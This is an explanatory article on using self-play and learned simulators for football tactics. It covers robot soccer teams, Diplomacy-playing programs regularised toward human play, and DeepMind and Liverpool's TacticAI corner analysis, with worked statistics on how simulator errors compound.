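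6. **Pass, dribble or shoot.** For each teammate except the goalkeeper, the robot multiplies the estimated chance that a pass arrives by the chance of then scoring. If a pass has an 80% chance of arriving and the receiver a 30% chance of scoring, the pass is worth 24%. The robot passes if this beats its other options.
7. **Move.** The learned skills carry out the decision.

Step 3 keeps the longest walk as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. Suppose two robots can fill two positions by walking 1 and 6 metres, or by walking 4 metres each. The first option has the shorter total distance, but the second gets the team into formation sooner.

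With ten outfield players there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible assignments, and checking them all took about 150 milliseconds, too long for a system that updates 60 times a second. B-Human therefore sorts the distances and replaces them with powers of two. In the example, 1, 4, 4 and 6 metres become 1, 2, 2 and 8, so the two options total 1 + 8 = 9 and 2 + 2 = 4. Each new value is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so minimising the total now avoids the longest walk. A standard algorithm can find the smallest total about 7,000 times faster than checking every assignment.

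These rules also avoid some of the problems that teammates have when they learn separately. A vote lets the whole team change formation at once, so no player has to try the new one alone and make things worse. The robots all follow the same written conventions, but they can still disagree if messages get lost. B-Human set up step 4 so that two robots would sometimes chase the ball rather than none.

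B-Human's robots learned how to kick, but people wrote the rules for choosing a pass, according to the team's paper. This contradicts a report in Electronics For You, a trade magazine, that the team had developed its passing strategies through deep reinforcement learning.

### Skild AI's 140 simulated years

In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI reported a result that relied much more on self-play. *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a policy that played football against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as its only objective. It learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. The company then ran the policy on a real humanoid robot.

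The policy started from S1, a general robot model that Skild AI had trained on data including human videos and recordings of people controlling robots remotely. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that before this stage, S1 practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human example to follow. DeepMind's 2021 work followed much the same order, from human movement to drills to self-play.

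Footage shows one robot playing against a person, and Skild AI says the policy can also play against another robot. The company reports early signs of passing in games with four players, far fewer than the 22 in an eleven-a-side match, and has left larger teams for a later release.

The announcement gives no scores, number of matches, win rate, count of falls or comparison with another program. It also leaves out how the company transferred the policy to the robot and how much computation the training took. It is good evidence that a policy from self-play can control a full humanoid in a game, but it doesn't show how well the robot plays. The 140 years are also far fewer than OpenAI Five's 45,000.

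### Why B-Human didn't learn its tactics

B-Human's success could be a sign that self-play isn't suited to robot teams. Liu and colleagues needed 4,096 simulation workers for six weeks to train teams of two, and an eleven-a-side match has 22 bodies instead of four. Errors in the simulator could spoil tactics as well as movements. If simulated passes arrive too often, for example, the team will learn to pass too much. A robot team also has to cope when a player leaves the pitch, which B-Human's rules handle by enlarging the zones of the missing player's neighbours.

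But B-Human may have lacked time. Hasselbring and colleagues had less than six months with their new robots. Their software from years of work with a smaller robot had well over 100 components, including ones for complex team play and passing. The old code for movement and for detecting the ball and other robots no longer worked, and they replaced both with learned systems. Much of the rest needed only minor changes, so they kept it. This suggests that they used learning mainly where they had to start again.

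The deadline can't be the whole explanation, because B-Human had already written its tactics by hand for the smaller robots, when it had years to try something else. It may have judged that learned tactics weren't worth the effort, or the robots may have moved too poorly for better tactics to matter much. Hasselbring and colleagues credit the 2026 results to both the old team software and the new walking and kicking that made it effective.

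The wins can't settle the question because they don't compare hand-written and learned tactics on equally capable robots. A fairly easy test would be to keep B-Human's learned skills fixed and use self-play only to learn how to choose positions, passes and shots. The problem would then be more like Google Research Football. The resulting program could play against the hand-written tactics in simulation first, then on real robots.

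B-Human plans to develop more sophisticated eleven-a-side tactics, but its main aim for 2027 is to track and play balls in the air.

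## Advising human teams from match data

Training can reshape every player in a simulated team to suit its tactics, but a coach has to work with the players the club already has. Those players differ in skill, get tired, and can practise only a few new ideas before the next match, so advice that helps one team may hurt another.

Suppose a team is deciding whether to pass its way out of defence. If it gets through the opponents' press, it has a 2% chance of scoring. If it loses the ball, the opponents have a 10% chance. When the team gets through with probability *p*, each attempt is worth

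0.02*p* − 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.12*p* − 0.10

goals, which is positive only if *p* is above 83%. A team that succeeds 90% of the time gains 0.008 goals per attempt, and one that succeeds 75% of the time loses 0.010. If tiredness lowers the first team's success rate to 80% late in the match, it should stop too.

Human opponents also differ from those in self-play. Professionals play close to an equilibrium at penalties, but a penalty is a simple, repeated choice, and nobody has shown that whole teams do the same in open play. Tuyls and colleagues point out that pressure, fatigue and relationships between players also affect decisions. An equilibrium policy would be safe against such opponents but might miss chances to exploit their habits. It would also need teammates who can carry out their roles in it.

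### Diplomacy and human habits

Self-play can prepare a program very badly for playing with people, as the board game Diplomacy shows. Seven players fight over a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. A unit often needs support from another unit, sometimes a rival's, and the support order must match the move exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must guess one another's intentions from the moves.

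Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, by self-play without human games. In a two-player version, DORA averaged 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players. Results were very different in the full game, for which the table shows how a single player scored against six copies of another program. An equal share is 14.3%. SearchBot is an older program that learned from human games.

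| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A different program playing against six copies of DORA scored almost nothing, but DORA did slightly worse than average when it played against SearchBots. It even did badly against copies of itself from another training run, much like the Hanabi programs with private codes. DORA did better against six copies of DipNet, a program that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, first trained on more than 150,000 human games. DORA scored 22.8% against them, but SearchBot scored 49.4%.

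MacQueen and Wright call this kind of weakness vulnerability, which is how far a policy's result can fall when it meets new players instead of its training partners. Seven copies of DORA playing each other must average 14.3%, so the result against the second run shows a vulnerability of at least 6.8 percentage points.

The repair is to keep the policy close to human play throughout self-play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a network to imitate recorded human moves. If τ is this network's policy, each player in self-play then maximises

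average result − λ·KL(π, τ)

This is the same kind of penalty as in magnetic mirror descent, except that the magnet is human play instead of random play. The best policy chooses each action *a* with probability proportional to τ(*a*)·e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the policy chooses B 11% of the time, so it barely departs from human habits. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always chooses B.

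The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits. It uses a small λ for most of its own moves, so it can account for those habits without copying people's mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one program, and the people didn't know which player was the program. Each program played 50 games.

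| Program | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so both versions of Diplodocus were clearly better than DORA, but their lead over BRBot could be luck. In a larger test against other programs, Diplodocus beat BRBot by 28–29% to 18%. Starting from human games wasn't enough, because without the pull, self-play drifted away from human play as training continued.

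The comparison with football is loose, because a football team needs its own players to understand the plan but doesn't need its opponents' cooperation. A self-play program might recommend a pass that works only if a teammate makes a run no human would think of, and the advice would fail for the same reason as DORA's support orders.

### The programme at DeepMind and Liverpool

In 2021, Tuyls and colleagues at DeepMind and Liverpool FC set out a research programme for advising human teams. Its long-term goal was an "Automated Video Assistant Coach" that would suggest tactics from match video. The programme used computer vision to extract information from the video and combined this with three kinds of analysis.

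**Prediction.** A model learns how players usually move from tracking data, which record every player's position many times a second.

In a **what-if simulation**, someone changes part of a recorded situation and a model predicts how the players would have responded. Tuyls and colleagues gave a model the paths of the ball and the attackers, and it predicted the defenders' movements. When they changed the ball's direction, it predicted that the goalkeeper would move to chase the ball.

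To apply game theory to match data, analysts group similar play into broad tactics, estimate how well each does against the others, and look for an equilibrium or a best response to the next opponent. Tuyls and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning could find counter-tactics, while the model also predicts how opponents would adapt. This would come close to self-play inside a simulator learned from real matches.

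They expected open play to be hard to analyse, partly because it has 22 active players and few goals. Much of the important play also happens away from the ball, such as when a forward's run opens space for a teammate, and records of passes and shots leave it out.

Tailoring advice to players makes the shortage of data worse. Tuyls and colleagues grouped Premier League players by style to see whether each group should take penalties differently, but two of the groups had only 73 and 60 penalties. Dividing 73 penalties among four combinations of shot and dive leaves about 18 for each. With so few penalties, a scoring rate near 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is too large for detailed advice.

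### How TacticAI analyses a corner

Corners avoid several of these problems. There are about ten in a match, they always start from the same place, and they offer an immediate chance to score. Teams plan them in advance, and the players have time to get into position, so one snapshot captures much of the plan. DeepMind and Liverpool therefore chose them for TacticAI, a program that predicts what will happen at a corner and suggests changes.

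*TacticAI* (Wang, Veličković and colleagues, 2024) represents the moment of the kick as a graph, a set of points with connections between them. Each of the 22 players is a point that records their position, velocity, height and weight, and whether they are the kicker. A connection between each of the 231 pairs of players records whether they are teammates or opponents. A neural network repeatedly updates its description of each player using a weighted mixture of the other players' descriptions. It learns how much weight to give each one, so a defender's description can depend mostly on the attacker nearby.

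The network also uses the symmetry of the pitch. A corner from the left is roughly a mirror image of one from the right, and flipping the pitch lengthways, sideways or both ways gives four versions of the same situation, including the original. TacticAI processes all four together in a way that guarantees matching predictions, so it doesn't have to learn each pattern four times. The symmetry isn't perfect, since most players are right-footed, but using it improved the predictions.

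Liverpool supplied data on 9,693 Premier League corners, of which 7,176 were complete enough to use. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of these and tested them on the rest. The player who touched the ball first was among TacticAI's top three predictions 78% of the time. Three players picked at random would include the right one 14% of the time, though ignoring players far from goal would improve on that.

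Predicting shots was harder. TacticAI did it in two steps:

chance of a shot = Σ (chance that player *i* touches the ball first) × (chance of a shot if player *i* does)

This raised its F1 score from 0.52 to 0.68, and using the pitch's symmetry raised it to 0.71. The F1 score balances false alarms against shots the model failed to predict, and equals 1 for perfect predictions.

Another network suggests changes. It learns to reconstruct the players' positions and velocities from a corner and a label for whether a shot followed. To improve the defending, a coach can change the label from "shot" to "no shot", and the network then generates an arrangement of defenders better suited to that outcome. In 100 corners that had led to shots, these changes lowered the predicted chance of a shot from 75% to 69%. In other corners, changes to the attacking team raised the predicted chance from 18% to 31%.

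Both results come from TacticAI's own shot predictor, which was trained on the same collection of corners. The method also finds arrangements that correlate with fewer shots, whether or not they prevent shots. If strong teams favour one formation, it will look effective even if their success has another cause.

TacticAI also moves one team while the other stays where it was. *NFL step-and-turn* (2026), a study of American football, warns that holding the other players' paths fixed will bias simulations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the teams may react to each other, and they limited their study to moderate changes.

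### Expert approval and goals

Five people from Liverpool FC assessed TacticAI: three data scientists, a video analyst and a coaching assistant. In a blind test, they tried to tell which of 50 corners were real and which TacticAI had generated. They did only slightly better than chance, and on average rated the generated corners as real about as often as the real ones.

The experts then compared 50 suggested changes with the original corners and judged whether each change improved the tactics. A majority favoured 45 of the 50, which is the source of the widely quoted 90%. Unlike in the blind test, the experts apparently knew which version was TacticAI's, which could have biased their judgments.

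Their approval is evidence that the suggestions made sense to professionals, which matters because coaches won't use advice that looks absurd, but it isn't evidence that they would lead to more goals. The experts worked for the club that helped develop the program, and they judged arrangements of players rather than results. Real players might carry out the changes badly, and opponents might respond to them. Wang and colleagues don't report a trial on the pitch.

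Such a trial would take a long time. Suppose 3% of a team's corners lead to goals and good advice raises this to 4%. By the two-standard-error rule, detecting the improvement would take

4 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² = 2,700

corners with the advice and another 2,700 without it. A team that takes five corners a match needs about 14 league seasons for each group. If all 20 Premier League clubs used the advice at a random half of their corners, the trial would take about a season and a half, but rival clubs have little reason to cooperate. Counting shots instead of goals would need fewer corners, although a change can produce more shots without producing better ones.

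### Simulators learned from matches

More recent research simulates how play develops after the snapshot. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Monte Carlo Pass Search*, trained a simulator of passes in open play on tracking data from five German league matches, as only seven were public. For each real pass, the program tries hundreds of alternatives and simulates the players' movements until someone touches the ball.

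The simulator's average error in predicting players' paths was less than half that of a method that assumes everyone keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. But the comparison favors the simulator, because the test counted only the best of its 20 predictions for each situation, while the constant-speed method can make only one.

Kang (2026), in *Monte Carlo Pass Search for Setpieces*, applied the approach to 249 corners and free kicks from 30 matches in Italy's Serie A. For each, the program considers about 180 deliveries and simulates them in four steps:

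1. It works out the ball's flight, with random errors like those of a real kicker.
2. It draws a likely destination for each player and moves the players towards these destinations.
3. It predicts whether the goalkeeper comes out and who touches the ball first.
4. It estimates the chance that the attackers shoot within three seconds and multiplies it by the chance that the shot goes in.

On average, the best delivery was worth 0.0085 more expected goals (xG) than the real one, an improvement of 28%. The better deliveries were usually flatter and more likely to reach an attacker before the goalkeeper. Over a season, the gain would come to about 1.4 goals per team if the simulator is accurate.

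Moving the attackers before the kick added another 0.0033 xG, mostly by bringing one more of them into the penalty area. However, the simulator does not model the risk of a counter-attack, which is an important reason to keep that player back.

Other projects simulate different parts of the game. *Modeling Matches as Language* (2026) estimates how a player would do at another club. It treats a match as a sequence of events and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. *TacEleven* (2025) generates open-play tactics from written instructions and uses a language model to pick the most promising. *Simulating Tracking Data to Advance Sports Analytics Research* (2025) uses Google Research Football to produce substitute tracking data, because few researchers have access to real data.

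One can also learn from recorded matches without building a simulator. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 matches from Japan's top division to estimate the value of every player's actions, including those away from the ball. Training moves each action's estimated value towards the reward that followed it plus the estimated value of the player's next action. The estimates therefore assume that everyone keeps playing as they did in the recordings, and don't describe an equilibrium.

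An earlier kind of model, which treated each player separately, rated running forward as the best option in 99.2% of situations away from the ball. With the new method, no option was rated best in more than 17.6% of them. This spread is more believable, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right, because picking at random among the nine options would also give an even spread, with about 11% for each.

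None of these projects appears to have used self-play to produce advice and then tested it on the pitch. A club may have done so privately, but no such trial turned up in the papers from 2025 and 2026.

### How a learned simulator goes wrong

An analyst could use self-play to advise a real team by having two policies play each other in one of these simulators. The main difficulty is that a simulator trained on real matches is reliable only for play that resembles those matches.

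Even a good simulator makes small errors, and each error can make the next one larger. If it puts a defender in slightly the wrong place, it then has to predict what happens from an arrangement that is less like those in its data. Suppose it adds an error of 10 centimetres every 0.4 seconds, and the existing error also grows by 10% each time. After *n* steps, the total error in metres is

0.1 × (1.1^*n* − 1) / 0.1 = 1.1^*n* − 1

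After 1.6 seconds, a typical flight time for the deliveries Kang studied, the error is 0.46 metres. After ten seconds it is 9.8 metres, compared with 2.5 metres if the errors only added up. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why it helps to stop at the first touch. Self-play would need the simulator to run for much longer.

Searching for the best action makes the problem worse because it favours actions that the simulator overrates. If 180 deliveries were equally good and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.005 xG, the highest-rated one would be overrated by about 0.014 xG. Kang measured a similar effect. The average gain was 0.014 xG when the same value model was used to choose and evaluate the deliveries, but fell to 0.004 xG when separately trained models evaluated the same choices. Averaging five models during the search largely solved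 this problem, and the gain of 0.0085 xG comes from that version.

Independent judges can't catch mistakes that all the models share. For example, Kang's simulated defenders leave 33–37% of attackers near the ball's landing point unmarked, compared with 24.5% in real matches. A self-play program could learn to rely on this loose marking, just as robot policies learn to exploit faulty physics in simulators.

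A simulator based on recorded matches can also get cause and effect wrong. Kickers aim where they expect teammates to run, so players and the ball arrive in the same places in the data. A model fitted to that data might make players follow the ball wherever someone kicks it. Kang therefore estimated how much a change in the ball's landing point causes players to adjust. When the landing point moves by a metre, attackers move only about 5 centimetres with it and defenders about 8, and the simulator's players now respond by similar amounts.

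Biasing self-play towards human play, as in Diplodocus, would help keep it within the range where a simulator is reliable. Kang did something similar by searching only among deliveries that resemble real ones, which reduced the average gain slightly, from 0.0085 to 0.0079 xG. However, the program can then no longer recommend anything very different from what teams already do, and discovering new strategies was a large part of self-play's appeal in Go and backgammon.
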